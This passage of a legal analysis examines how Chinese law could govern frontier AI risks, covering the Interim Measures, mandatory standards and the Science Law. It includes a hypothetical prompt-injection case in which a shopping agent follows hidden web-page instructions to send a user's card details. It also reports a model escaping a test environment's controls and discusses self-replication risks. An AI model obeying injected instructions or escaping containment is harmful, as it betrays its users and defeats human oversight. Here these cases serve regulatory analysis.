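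That new provision would need its own basis in a higher-ranking norm, because the Measures are only a departmental rule. The CAC could plausibly base a test of a model's hacking skills on the Cybersecurity Law's duties to prevent attacks. A test of biological knowledge would have to rest on something like the general ethics duty in Article 28 of the Data Security Law, or on a loose reading of the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause.

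The numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 for discriminatory or politically unacceptable output show that regulators are comfortable with testing models against numbers. Zhang and colleagues also cite these marks as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards", but they are weak evidence that regulators would measure how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, which requires different expertise and sometimes secret test material.

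Updates are another practical problem, because a test at first launch would miss a dangerous skill that the model acquired in a later version, unless the CAC required a new assessment after major upgrades. The CAC recorded only one change to a filed service in September and October 2026, when its list had more than a thousand services. AI companies revise their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently do not lead to a published change.

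Article 17 thus supports a procedure more than a legal duty. The CAC could probably get a developer to run a biological test by holding up its filing. But if the developer launched without the test, the CAC would struggle to identify which provision the developer had broken.

### What inspectors can ask for

Article 19 lets regulators examine a service after launch. Providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. They must also give necessary technical and data support. The English translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has "models" where the Chinese has "scale" (*guimo*), so an English reader could think that Article 19 expressly requires providers to explain their models.

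Nevertheless, "technical support" is broad enough to include giving inspectors access to a model for testing, which makes Article 19 more useful for capability risk than its neutral wording suggests. An inspector who suspected that a chatbot could write working attack code could ask the provider to help confirm it. But Article 19 sets no standard for the model to meet, so a poor result would matter only if it revealed a breach of another duty.

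The police have separate inspection powers under rules that took effect on 1 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), they can test a company's ability to review information and, after giving notice, try to break into its network if it is not critical infrastructure. Their checklist includes content controls, recommendation algorithms, defences against intrusion and the repair of known vulnerabilities. Inspections could expose poor protection of model weights, but the checklist has no item on what a model can help users do.

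### Where the penalties come from

Article 21 contains few sanctions of its own. When a provider breaches the Measures, the authorities must punish it under the four laws named in Article 1, or under other laws and administrative regulations. They may use the Measures' own sanctions only if none of these covers the breach. Those sanctions are a warning, a public notice of criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, the authorities must order it to suspend the service.

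The penalty for breaching the Measures depends on whether another law has one that matches the breach. If a chatbot spreads prohibited content and its provider does not stop it, the natural match is Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, which carries fines of up to 10 million yuan. The match is imperfect because Article 69 mainly enforces a duty over what users publish, and a chatbot's answer is the provider's own output, but regulators would probably apply it anyway. Poor security for training data can lead to a fine under the Network Data Security Management Regulations.

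A matching penalty in other laws is harder to find for skipping the Article 17 assessment. The network and data laws penalise insecure systems, unmanaged content and unassessed important data, and an unassessed chatbot may involve none of these. In that case, the provider would face only the sanctions in the Measures. The same is probably true of a provider whose labelling rules are unclear.

PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text removed the April 2023 draft's fines and its power to end a service permanently. Oddly, the Measures omit the small fine that a departmental rule may create but include an order to suspend the service, which such a rule may not create on its own.

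The CAC could defend the suspension as a temporary way to stop an ongoing violation, not a punishment. This defence is most convincing when a service is still producing illegal material and the order ends once the provider fixes the problem. If the CAC suspended a chatbot for a fixed term of one month after the provider had already corrected the problem, the order would look much more like a penalty, and the provider could argue that a departmental rule cannot authorise it. Few providers would want to challenge the CAC this way, because it also handles their filings.

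### What the authorities have punished

In 2026 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gave further totals of 5.61 million pieces of content, more than 49,000 accounts, and over 2,400 websites and apps. The two sets of figures apparently cover different periods or count different things, so adding them would be unwise.

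The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that harms minors. The CAC's published examples included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures. Authorities also penalised websites and platforms that hosted AI agents with sexually explicit pictures, descriptions or dialogue. Xinhua does not say which legal articles the authorities applied in these cases or how large any fines were.

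The People's Daily reports that the authorities penalised the company behind the Beijing avatar app that collected too much data, after finding violations of the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other rules. This is how Article 21 is meant to work, with the sanction coming from a higher law, although the newspaper does not mention the Measures.

None of these examples concerned a dangerous capability. That is only weak evidence about enforcement as a whole, because the CAC described a handful of cases out of tens of thousands, and officials might prefer not to publicise a case about attack code. The campaign's stated targets are better evidence of its priorities, and they all concern what AI systems produce and who might see it.

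Much of the enforcement also happens through other companies. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their vetting of developers and rechecked apps they already listed, according to Xinhua. In July 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT and told developers that they lacked the necessary permits, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). App stores can easily check for a permit or a filing number, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an app's model could help someone attack a power grid.

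### Services that imitate people

China has since extended its rules to harms that a content filter can miss. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. It issued the final version with four other departments in April 2026, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported. The rules, which took effect in July, address emotional dependence and self-harm, among other problems.

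The December draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, covered services to the public in mainland China that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles and that interact with people emotionally. Han Kun's commentary, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, says "emotional interaction" may need further definition. It is debatable whether an ordinary assistant becomes a virtual companion by sounding sympathetic when a user mentions a divorce.

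These rules go beyond content control because users can become dependent through conversations in which every message is acceptable. For example, a censor would find nothing to delete if a companion chatbot told a lonely user every night how much it had missed him. To address this, a provider has to pay attention to how the user changes over time and how the system responds. Article 10 of the 2023 Measures contained a narrower version of this idea, requiring providers to prevent minors from relying too heavily on generative AI or becoming addicted to it.

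According to GMT8 Press, the final rules also require providers to manage security throughout a service's life, including deployment, operation, upgrades and termination. Upgrades matter for companions because users can become distressed when a familiar character suddenly behaves differently. A similar requirement for frontier models would address dangerous skills that appear in later versions.

The draft listed far more legal bases than the 2023 Measures did, adding the Civil Code, the Network Data Security Management Regulations, the regulations protecting minors online and the Internet Information Services Measures. Han Kun explains that the CAC had to rely on other laws because China has no statute specifically on AI, and that media reports of extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent.

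Duties on companion services show how the CAC can respond to a new AI risk without waiting for the legislature. The Civil Code protects people's lives and health, but it contains no duty to watch for emotional dependence on a chatbot. If that general protection can support duties on companion services, the CAC could argue that it also supports a duty to check whether a chatbot helps people build weapons. The comparison is imperfect, since a companion's provider deals directly with the person at risk, while the victims of a weapon are strangers to the provider. Still, the companion duties are a better precedent for frontier safety than most of the campaign against illegal content.

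The new rules do not fill the gap. The draft covered services that form an emotional relationship with their users, so it would not have applied to an expert coding agent with no personality, even one that was very good at breaking into networks. Article 3 of the draft referred to preventing "abuse and loss of control" (*lanyong shikong*), but this phrase imposed no duty on providers to test for escape. Although *shikong* is also the usual word for AI escaping human control, the phrase describes the state's approach to regulating companion services.

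### A registered chatbot that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a company in Shenzhen runs a general chatbot that has completed its filing. A user with some laboratory training has repeatedly failed to grow a dangerous virus. Over several evenings, the chatbot explains what he is probably doing wrong, and he gets past a step he had been stuck on. The company's staff find the conversations a month later.

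The Measures apply because the company offers the chatbot to the public, and the company has met its duties under Article 17. If the assessment contained no biological test, the company did not break the rules by launching without one, and the authorities would have to look at what happened after the launch.

It is uncertain whether the answers were illegal. Article 4(1) bans content that advocates terrorism, but advice about laboratory technique does not do that. It also bans content that endangers national security, which fits better if the virus could cause an epidemic. The company would reply that much of the same advice appears in textbooks, which do not endanger national security. That argument is weaker when the help is more specific, and here the chatbot corrected the user's own mistakes, which a textbook could not do.

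Article 4(1) also covers other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, so a clearer ban elsewhere would settle much of the argument. Such a ban may come from a new draft revision of the State Council's Internet Information Services Measures, an administrative regulation, which the CAC published in July 2026. Article 24 of the draft would ban content that teaches criminal methods or concerns the making or trading of prohibited or controlled items. If the virus were a controlled item, instructions for producing it would probably become illegal content, whatever the user's motives or the chatbot's tone.

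Article 22 of the draft would also require internet services to take technical and other measures to prevent, detect and stop their use for crime. This would improve on Article 14 of the Measures because a company could no longer wait until it discovered a violation before acting. A regulator could argue that a company cannot prevent biological crimes without first testing whether its chatbot can help people commit them. The company could respond that ordinary monitoring of suspicious accounts is enough. The draft does not mention testing models, so its text would not settle this dispute.

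The authorities could also use Article 4(4) of the Measures, because helping to grow a dangerous virus could endanger people's health. But if the user never completed the virus, the authorities would have to argue that a risk to unknown people is enough. The Chinese verb, *weihai*, can mean either to endanger or to harm, so a cautious regulator might prefer a case in which someone had fallen ill.

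Once the staff discovered the conversations, the company's duties under Article 14 would depend on whether the answers were illegal content. If they were, the company would have to stop producing them, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If the answers were legal but the user's project was not, the company would have to act against his account, keep the records and report him. Other laws, including biosecurity and criminal law, would determine whether the project was illegal.

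A careful company would do all of this without settling the legal question. The question matters if a company closes the user's account but leaves the chatbot unchanged, because the authorities could then object only if they classed the answers themselves as illegal content. Even with retraining, the model might learn to refuse that user's questions but still answer reworded versions of them, because refusing a request does not remove the knowledge behind it.

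The authorities could use Article 19 to ask what biological material the company had used in training and to get help reproducing the conversations. They might find that the model's knowledge came from thousands of ordinary, lawfully obtained virology papers, in which case Article 7 would be of little use.

If the answers were prohibited content and the company had failed to deal with them, the authorities could seek a fine under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law. The highest tier of fines would be hard to apply if the company caught the user in time. If no higher law covered the breach, the authorities could use Article 21 of the Interim Measures to issue a warning, public criticism and a correction order. They could then suspend the service if the company refused to correct the breach or the case was serious. A company that acted promptly and reported the user might face no penalty at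 all.

In a draft released for public comment, the National Data Administration proposed that AI companies could reduce or avoid liability if they follow the law and take reasonable measures against harmful output, according to ET Net's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). This could benefit a company that tested its chatbot's biological knowledge before launch. But the proposal describes harmful output as illegal content, violations of privacy and copyright, and departures from mainstream values, so a company might reasonably conclude that its existing content filter is enough.

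If the user worked on a vaccine at an authorised laboratory, his project would be legal and the company would have no illegal activity to report. The chatbot would have given the same answers, and it may have had no way to tell whether he was authorised.

If the user had instead downloaded the model's weights and run them on his own computer, the company would have had no conversations to discover or account to close. The Measures would probably not have applied to his copy, because the company would not have been providing him with a service.

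## Mandatory national standards

The pre-launch assessment under the Interim Measures is drawn largely from GB/T 45654-2025, which is only a recommended standard. A mandatory national standard would be binding. China already has one for labelling AI-generated material, and in June 2026 it ordered work on another, for the security of AI agents.

Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, argue that even a mandatory standard is not law. It contains technical requirements, not legal rights and duties, and companies have to follow it only because a statute requires them to. A safety duty in a standard is therefore only as enforceable as the statutes that require compliance with it.

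### From technical requirement to legal duty

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of the relevant national standards. Article 11, which sets out the law's general duty on anyone who runs a network, refers to the same requirements. Article 25 of the NPCSC's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), the Standardization Law, prohibits anyone from producing, selling, importing or providing a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard.

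Article 10 of the Standardization Law calls for mandatory national standards where technical requirements protect people's health, lives and property, national security or the environment, or meet the basic needs of economic and social management. This scope is much wider than cybersecurity. It would easily cover a test of whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen, which fits the Cybersecurity Law badly.

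A mandatory standard also avoids the main weakness of a testing rule based on the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause, which is doubt over the CAC's authority to add the duty. The legislature has already ordered companies to comply with mandatory standards, and the State Council approves the text of each standard or authorises its approval.

The State Administration for Market Regulation set out the procedure in *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), its rules on mandatory national standards. A department that proposes a standard must name the authority that will enforce it and the laws, regulations or departmental rules under which that authority can act against violations. All the technical requirements must be mandatory and verifiable. "Models shall be safe" would not count as verifiable, but a requirement that an agent ask the user before making any payment would, because a laboratory can test it.

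### Which law supplies the penalty

Article 62 of the Cybersecurity Law sets no penalty for supplying a product that falls short of a standard. It refers to violations of Article 24, which covers standards, but it penalizes only three listed acts, and this is not one of them. Breach of Article 11 carries no specific penalty either.

The exception is key network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products, such as firewalls, which Article 25 of the CSET translation requires to pass certification or testing against mandatory standards before sale. Under Article 63, a company that sells them without passing faces an order to stop selling, confiscation of its gains and a fine of up to five times those gains. The CAC and other departments could try to add AI systems to their catalogue of such products, but a general chatbot is neither network equipment nor a security product in the ordinary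 sense.

For everything else, the sanctions come from laws other than the Cybersecurity Law. Article 37 of the Standardization Law refers regulators to the Product Quality Law, the Import and Export Commodity Inspection Law, the Consumer Rights Protection Law, and other laws and administrative regulations. Under the same article, the violation also goes on the company's credit record.

The Product Quality Law (中华人民共和国产品质量法, last amended in 2018) has the most obvious penalty. Article 49 punishes the sale of products that breach national health and safety standards with a fine of up to three times the value of the goods and, in serious cases, loss of the business licence. But the law covers only products, which Article 2 defines as things processed or made for sale. A phone with an agent installed is clearly a product. An agent that runs on the developer's servers looks more like a service,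 and weights that anyone may download for free are not for sale.

The Consumer Rights Protection Law fits a hosted agent better because it covers services. If a service does not meet requirements for the safety of people or property, and no other law sets a penalty, Article 56 allows a fine of up to ten times the unlawful gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if there are none. Regulators can also suspend the business. But the law protects people who buy or use goods or services for daily life, so a bank that gives its staff an agent is not a consumer. And when a user tells an agent to break into a stranger's server, the user's own safety is not at risk.

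Older legislation is of little help. The State Council's 1990 regulations implementing the Standardization Law (*中华人民共和国标准化法实施条例*) date from a time when standards mostly concerned factories, farms and building sites, though a Shanghai government database marks them as still in force.

Divided responsibility also complicates enforcement. Market regulators usually apply the product and consumer laws, while the CAC oversees AI security standards, so the CAC might have to refer a case to a regulator that does not understand the standard.

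Two other routes seem more practical. A regulator could treat a failure to meet the standard as a "security defect" under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law. A provider that knew of the defect and did not fix it would then fall within Article 62. The regulator could also rely on the prohibition in the Standardization Law and order the company to stop supplying the service until it complies. Because the law itself forbids the supply, such an order is plainly a correction, and the company would struggle to argue that the agency had imposed a suspension without authority.

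### Four kinds of document

English accounts often call all of the following "standards" or "rules", although their legal force differs a great deal.

| Kind of document | AI example | Must companies follow it? | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Yes | No lawful supply; penalties from other laws |
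| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | No, unless a law or the company's own declaration makes it binding | Possible trouble with filing; civil liability if the company has declared that it follows it |
| Practice guide from a technical committee | Draft general guide on the security of AI applications (January 2026) | No | None |
| Governance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | No | None |

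GB 45438-2025 took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside labelling measures from the CAC and three other bodies. The measures determine who must label what, and the standard specifies the label. It covers visible labels for people and hidden ones in a file's metadata, with details such as the minimum height of text on a picture (5 per cent of the picture's shortest side). This is content control, because labels warn people about what they are looking at but don't limit what a model can do. Frontier safety rules could still usefully follow the same pattern, with a short rule that creates the duty and a standard that supplies the numbers.

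Although GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, regulators use it when they handle filings under the Interim Measures. Article 27 of the Standardization Law also requires companies to publish which standards they follow and to provide services that meet those standards. A chatbot provider that advertised compliance with GB/T 45654-2025 but did not comply could be liable to its customers under Article 36, though the law sets no fine for this.

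None of the standard's 31 listed risks is a dangerous capability. Eight concern prohibited political and social content, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct and seven concern the rights of individuals. The remaining two concern answers that are not accurate or reliable enough for specialised services such as medical advice. The risk closest to a dangerous capability is harm to other people's physical or mental health, which the standard lists beside damage to reputation and misuse of portraits, as Article 4(4) of the Interim Measures does.

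The tests do not measure capabilities either. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They need another 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent, and 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The refusal test comes closest to a capability test, since a provider could include questions about explosives or malware. But it measures only whether the model declines when asked directly, whereas a capability test would measure what the model could do for someone who got round the refusal.

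The February 2024 technical document that preceded the standard addressed longer-term risks. It urged providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

Practice guides come from the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standardisation committee (TC260). The preface to its draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) describes them as technical documents that publicise standards and offer guidance. Their advantage is that they can be issued faster than mandatory standards. TC260 opened a consultation on one set of agent guidelines on 31 March 2026, closed it two weeks later and issued the final text on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*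 (2026). A mandatory standard normally needs sixty days for public comment alone.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the only one of the four that directly addresses capability risk. Version 2.0, from September 2025, lists as risks the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the automation of cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the Framework includes the risk that an advanced AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. The Framework is not binding on its own, and would affect a developer only if a rule or standard adopted its contents.

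It is also no longer the latest version, since the government issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, in *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*, lists excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials among the agent risks that version 3.0 covers. These risks are more ordinary than self-replication and much easier to write into a standard.

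### The planned standard for AI agents

China's Standardization Administration included the plan in notice No. 41, dated 27 June 2026 (国家标准委, 2026). The plan is listed first among 29 mandatory standards, most of them for machinery such as woodworking saws and hedge trimmers.

| Item | Detail |
|---|---|
| Title | 智能体应用安全基本要求; officially in English, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application" |
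| Plan number | 20263116-Q-252 |
| Status | Mandatory; a new standard, not a revision |
| Department in charge | The CAC |
| Technical committee | TC260 |
| Drafting bodies | China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre |
| Project period | 18 months |
| Draft text | Apparently none published by early December 2026 |

The drafters have eighteen months from the notice, until late December 2027, and can ask for up to a year more. Once they submit the text, approval should normally take at most two months. Companies then get a transition period, which was about six months for the labelling standard. If the drafters use all their time but need no extension, the standard will probably come into force around mid-2028.

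The notice does not define the scope. A report in the People's Posts and Telecommunications News, which Xinhua republished as *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), says the standard focuses on agent products and services for the public. The report lists information leaks, loss of control over permissions, tool misuse and departure from the intended goal as growing threats. The standard is supposed to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation.

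*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by China Mobile engineers, gives some indication of what those tests might look like. It proposes 55 metrics in four groups, with static tests, dynamic tests and simulated attacks. The engineers submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body for internet standards, so it is not a draft of the Chinese standard. But because China Mobile already has these metrics, it is unlikely to start from scratch as a drafter of that standard.

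The policy behind the plan is the opinions on AI agents that the CAC issued in May 2026 with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) accompanied them on 8 May, seven weeks before the notice. The opinions define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. According to policycn's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, they distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make alone. An agent must not exceed what the user has authorised.

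The opinions also name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. They are a policy document, as *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026) acknowledges even while calling them "new rules", and a policy document cannot create a penalty. Reuters therefore overstates their force when it describes them as "rules" that "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

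A mandatory standard could turn parts of this policy into binding duties. For instance, the rule that an agent must stay within its authorisation is fairly easy to turn into a test. But the notice and the opinions are linked only by subject and timing. The notice does not cite the opinions, and the opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security, whereas the plan apparently covers agents for the public in any field.

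### Regulating what an agent does

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told reporters on 1 September 2026 that AI risks were moving from harmful content to autonomous actions, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, similarly wrote in the Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) that the danger has grown from technical failure to decisions that nobody controls.

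Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find a cheap printer. One of the web pages it reads contains hidden instructions to send the user's saved card details to another address, and the agent follows them. A content filter would not flag this, since neither the page nor the agent's reply contains a forbidden word. If a standard set limits on the agent's permissions, testers could detect the problem in a laboratory by planting such pages and counting how often the agent followed the instructions. Such limits would be a technical duty about conduct, and the planned standard could well be the first *mandatory standard* to impose one for general-purpose AI.

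However, it may not be the first binding duty of this kind. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. According to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* (2026), the tests a device must pass to connect to China's telecommunications networks will include checks on its agents. An agent may not force access to an app whose developer has not agreed, and app stores must act against agents that have not been checked. The notice is not a departmental rule, but phone makers can hardly ignore its conditions because they need the network licence to sell phones.

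The notice also covers updates, which the Interim Measures handle poorly. A manufacturer that upgrades an agent on phones already in use must submit a plan before the upgrade and a report after it, and experts must assess the upgrade before the full launch. A frontier safety regime would need similar requirements for new versions of a model.

The more serious doubt is whether an agent's good conduct has much to do with the dangers of frontier AI. The standard's known aims mostly protect users from their own agents. If a user tells an agent to find a way into a hospital's network and authorises every step, the agent can do so without leaking his data, exceeding its permissions or departing from the goal he gave it. It could pass every test in the shopping example and still be extremely dangerous to the hospital. Only the reference to misuse of tools might cover this case, and it could just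 as easily mean misuse by an attacker who has hijacked the agent.

The scope also leaves gaps. Reuters reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A standard for public services would not govern how a developer contains an agent in a laboratory, because that agent is not a service for the public. When a model's weights can be downloaded, the supplier is whoever builds an agent on them, not the company that trained the model.

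### Standards as a route to frontier duties

Even so, a mandatory standard is the most likely way for China to adopt its first binding capability requirement. The statutory basis already exists and clearly covers health and national security. Issuing a standard takes about two years, while the last amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took three years from its first public draft. The regulator can also amend individual requirements later without starting a new standards project.

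A statute can order a developer to assess "serious risks", and a standard can then supply the detail that frontier safety needs, such as how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task, what tools it may use and what score is too high. TC260 has experience of setting numerical requirements for content, and the industry has started to accept similar ideas for agents. In November 2026 twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, announced a voluntary pact that includes risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour (联合早报, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, 2026). Standards often draw on voluntary texts like this. The China Software Industry Association had already published *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a voluntary standard on the security of agents' actions.

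The market regulator also plans to make voluntary standards on identity codes for AI agents mandatory in due course, according to ET Net's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). An identity code would help investigators trace an agent after it had done damage, but would not prevent the damage.

Companies bring technical knowledge to the drafting of standards, but they also have a commercial interest in the result. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped to draft TC260's general guide on AI applications, and Article 16 of the Cybersecurity Law expressly supports companies' participation in national standards. China Mobile, which leads the work on agents, has a commercial interest as a large supplier of networks and computing power. The market regulator's rules provide some protection, because they bar drafters from the technical review and require an opportunity for public comment.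 But a company can still get a lenient threshold without sitting on the review panel if it is the party that knows which thresholds its own and its competitors' products can meet.

Excluding industry would also cause problems, because a standard on dangerous capabilities written without China's leading developers of frontier models might test for outdated dangers. None of the three drafting bodies is among those developers. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar, observes in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Legal Daily, 2026) that the technology, business models and division of labour for agents have not settled. Eighteen months is quick for a legal instrument, but several generations of models will appear in that time.

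The Standardization Law requires the full text of a mandatory standard to be free to the public, which creates a problem for frontier AI that ordinary products don't raise. Publishing a list of test questions on how to grow a pathogen would be hazardous, and developers could train their models to pass the test. The drafters could avoid this by publishing the method and the pass mark and having an approved laboratory keep the questions confidential, although developers might then complain that they could not verify the requirement themselves.

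The limit to products and services is harder to overcome. Article 25 of the Standardization Law prohibits even producing a non-conforming product, so a regulator might argue that the prohibition starts to apply during training. That argument is weak for a model that nobody intends to sell. Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law provides a better argument because it applies mandatory standards to anyone who builds or operates a network, whether or not they have customers. Under that article, a standard on containing agents during tests or guarding a powerful model's weights could bind a developer even if it ran its models only in-house. But to fine the developer under the Cybersecurity Law, regulators would have to show that it had also broken Article 23. Under Article 26 of the Standardization Law, the technical requirements for exported products and services depend on the contract, so a developer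 with only foreign customers could largely escape a standard on its services.

None of these laws creates a standing duty to look for catastrophic risks. A standard sets the requirements its drafters thought of, and a company that meets them has complied even if its model has acquired a dangerous skill that the tests do not cover. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring a process, because the market regulator's rules allow standards for processes as well as products and services. For example, a standard could require the provider of a general-purpose model to repeat specified tests for hacking and biological knowledge after each major upgrade and keep the results for inspectors.

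Filing may also give the CAC a better opportunity to check compliance. According to Zhao Jingwu, the national informatisation plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for improved assessment and filing of agents. If the CAC required proof at filing that an agent meets the standard, it could stop a non-compliant agent before launch, without first having to find a basis for a fine in the consumer protection law.

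## Laws on research ethics, emergencies and dangerous materials

A developer can train a powerful model and use it internally to write software without ever offering it to the public. The Interim Measures exclude research and in-house use, and a mandatory standard for products and services would mostly not cover such a model either. The network and data laws do apply, but they only require the company to protect its systems and files and don't require it to find out what the model can do.

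Several other statutes could fill this gap because they regulate research, emergencies or dangerous technology whether or not a company has customers. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress ("the Science Law") is the most promising because it covers research directly.

### A ban on dangerous research

Most of the Science Law concerns funding, institutions and scientists' careers. The NPCSC revised it in December 2021, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2022. Article 107 prohibits research, development and application that endanger national security, the public interest or human health, or that violate research integrity or ethics.

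The ban covers a finished model that a company uses only in-house, because the Chinese text uses the word *yingyong*, which means "application" or "use". The official English version, China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), instead refers to "R&D and commercialization activities", which would seem to leave out internal use.

Article 107 is a far better statutory basis for safety rules than the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law. It binds companies, applies even where there is no public service or incident, and covers biological weapons as well as hacking. A ministry that issued a rule against particular kinds of dangerous AI research would be implementing an existing prohibition, even on the strict reading of the Legislation Law.

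Deciding when research "endangers" anything is difficult. Studying a deadly virus does not in itself break the ban, but handling it carelessly might. By the same reasoning, training a model that can break into computer networks is probably lawful if the developer keeps the model under control, but may be unlawful if the developer leaves the weights on a badly protected server. Article 107 does not list any capabilities that are too dangerous for any company to create, though a regulator could argue that some are. It also does not require developers to check whether their research is dangerous.

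Under Article 112, the authorities order a violator to correct its conduct. If the violator received public research money or made illegal gains, the authorities must also end the project, recover the money and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties "according to law", and temporarily bar the violator from publicly funded research and from applying for permits for the research concerned.

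The words "according to law" mean that the authorities can impose a fine only if another statute provides for one. The second paragraph of Article 112, however, itself requires a fine for anyone who fabricates results or sells academic papers. The Science Law alone would therefore allow a fine for faking the data from a dangerous experiment, but not for carrying out the experiment.

The power to end a project is also limited. If a privately funded developer earns nothing from an unreleased model, the authorities have no public money to recover and no gains to confiscate. They could still order a correction, and correcting a banned activity may well mean stopping it. But the company could argue that the legislature dealt with termination separately and attached conditions to it.

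The Chinese text also allows the researchers' own employer to issue the correction order, which the English version omits. This makes sense for a university with a reckless professor, but it achieves little when a company's management approved the project.

### Ethics committees

Article 103 of the Science Law requires companies, universities and research institutions to set up an ethics review mechanism under "relevant regulations of the state" and to review their research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued detailed rules in 2023. These took effect that December and are translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

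An organisation that works on AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the 2023 measures do not define. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. A company whose committee is not able to do the work must commission another committee in writing.

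The review works as follows:

1. The project leader assesses the ethical risks and, if the project falls within the measures, applies to the committee with a research plan, control measures and an emergency plan.
2. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits. For projects involving algorithms, it also checks whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.
3. It generally decides within 30 days, and two-thirds of the members present must approve the project.
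4. It reviews approved projects again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

Projects on a special list also need a second review by outside experts. The provincial authority or the ministry responsible for the industry appoints a panel of at least five, none of them from the committee that conducted the first review. Four of the seven items on the 2023 list concern biology or medicine, such as altering human embryos. The other three cover systems that combine humans and machines, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems.

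Article 47 lists the main violations, which include skipping a review, forging documents and going beyond the approved project. It sets no penalties for them, but refers to other laws and regulations. The ministry's website lists the 2023 measures as normative documents, which rank too low to create penalties. For a company that skips a review, the closest sanction is probably in Article 113 of the Science Law, which covers breaches of the rules for managing research. It provides for a correction order, a warning or public criticism, and the loss of public funding, but no fine.

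### The 2026 measures for AI

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened a consultation on separate ethics measures for AI on 7 August 2025 and issued the final text with other agencies on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). The measures are now in force on a trial basis. They add detail to a duty that the Science Law already imposes, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) makes them sound optional by calling them a "trial guideline".

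The AI measures keep the 2023 procedure and add more specific criteria. The criterion most relevant to frontier safety is whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. The committee assesses whether the model can handle extreme situations and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. An agent that ignored its instructions should fail this part of the review, but one that carried out a criminal's instructions might pass.

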